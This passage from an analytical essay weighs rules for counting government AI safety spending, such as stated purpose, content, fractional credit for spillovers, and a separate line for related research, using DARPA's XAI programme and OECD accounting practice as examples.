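Supporters of the count fairly object that the purpose rule hides useful research. A minister who sees a zero next to explainability in a table of safety spending might conclude that cutting its funding would not reduce safety. That conclusion would be wrong if the research trains people who later work on oversight.

But it is a mistake to read a spending figure as a measure of usefulness. The cancer total leaves out some research on the blood-brain barrier, and nobody concludes that this research is useless to cancer patients. A clear label helps, such as "research whose stated aim is AI safety" instead of just "AI safety research". A separate line for related research helps more, because it shows the minister the explainability grants without claiming that anyone funded them to make AI safe.

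### Credit that arrives years later

Spillovers usually become visible long after the money is spent. When DARPA requested $26 million for XAI for 2020, nobody could have included the benefits of ROME, which didn't exist until 2022, so a rule that credits grants for their spillovers would not have helped set that budget. The rule would also change old totals. The XAI figure for 2018 would have gone up when researchers adopted causal tracing and might go up again if an auditor used it, so the result of comparing 2018 with 2026 would depend on when someone did the comparison.

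The OECD faces a similar question with government loans for research, and it counts only the loss the government expects when it makes the loan. If the government later forgives the debt, the OECD records that separately, because forgiveness doesn't pay for any new research. It doesn't revise the original figure in light of later information.

Defenders of counting can answer that funders often act on forecasts. If past explainability grants turned out to have safety benefits worth 5% of their cost, a government could count 5% of new grants as safety spending in advance, much as an insurer sets premiums from past claims. This is reasonable in principle, but an insurer has thousands of claims to go on, while the record of explainability spillovers consists of a few methods and a few careers. The illustrative estimates for XAI-style programmes ran from 0.9% to 12%, a range too wide to be much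 use in a budget.

### Harmful side effects

If unplanned benefits count, unplanned harms should too. Better training software helps safety researchers, but it also helps companies build more capable models sooner, which leaves less time to work out how to oversee them. Suppose the $10 million software grant does $1 million worth of good for safety and $4 million worth of harm. Its net contribution is then minus $3 million, and the fractional total for the four grants falls from $13 million to $9 million, which is less than the cost of the one grant that was for safety.

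Interpretability research can have this problem too, which is why some people in the alignment community opposed publishing it. Nobody has measured these harms, but leaving them out while estimating benefits that are just as hard to measure would bias the total upwards.

The OECD's climate figures are based on what donors were trying to do, so they exclude unplanned benefits as well as harms. The OECD advises donors not to give the mitigation marker to the most carbon-intensive projects, such as oil and gas extraction, even when the project is linked to a cut in emissions. It doesn't deduct these projects from the climate total. A defender of counting side benefits might cite this as a precedent for not subtracting harms, but it doesn't justify ignoring harms in a count that includes unplanned benefits.

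### Choosing a rule

The purpose rule is best for comparing budgets between countries or years. A government can apply it as soon as it approves a grant, later events don't change the figure, and each dollar counts once. The figure also shows what a government has decided to do about the problem, which is usually what people want to know from such comparisons. Under this rule, none of XAI's funding counts, because DARPA's stated aim was to help users.

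Under the purpose rule, a ministry could raise its total by renaming its explainability programme "AI safety" without changing any of the research. This problem will probably get worse as AI safety becomes more popular with funders. Anyone comparing budgets should therefore read a sample of the funded projects, as the Federation of American Scientists did with NSF's awards, and report any growth from relabelling separately.

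Measuring neglect is different because a problem is neglected when little useful work is being done relative to its importance. A funder deciding where to put the next $10 million therefore needs to know about relevant research whatever its motive. The purpose rule alone would overstate how neglected AI safety is, while the content rule would understate it by counting a study of units in image networks as equal to research designed for overseeing advanced models.

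The separate line suits this best. In the example, the funder would see $10 million of safety research and $10 million of closely related research and could judge how far the related work reduces the need for more. For XAI, the related research would be the part that studied model internals. If that part was 30% to 50% of the roughly $73.4 million in the budget documents, as in the illustrative estimate, the line would show $22 million to $37 million. The funder would have to treat other causes the same way before ranking them.

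Spillovers belong in a review of past grants. Reviewers want to know what the money achieved, whether or not it was planned, and they can use hindsight. The fractional rule comes closest to what they need, provided they apply it to every grant in the same way. They should credit a failed safety grant with only what it achieved, subtract harms, and allow for what would have happened anyway. When several funders supported one result, as five did for ROME, their shares of the credit shouldn't add up to more than the whole.

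Reviewers would also do better to estimate the value of the benefits than to divide up the costs. If a $1 million grant saved $40 million worth of work, the saving would be larger than any fraction of the grant. That would be a good reason to fund similar research again, but it would be a mistake to add the saving to a table of what governments spent on AI safety.
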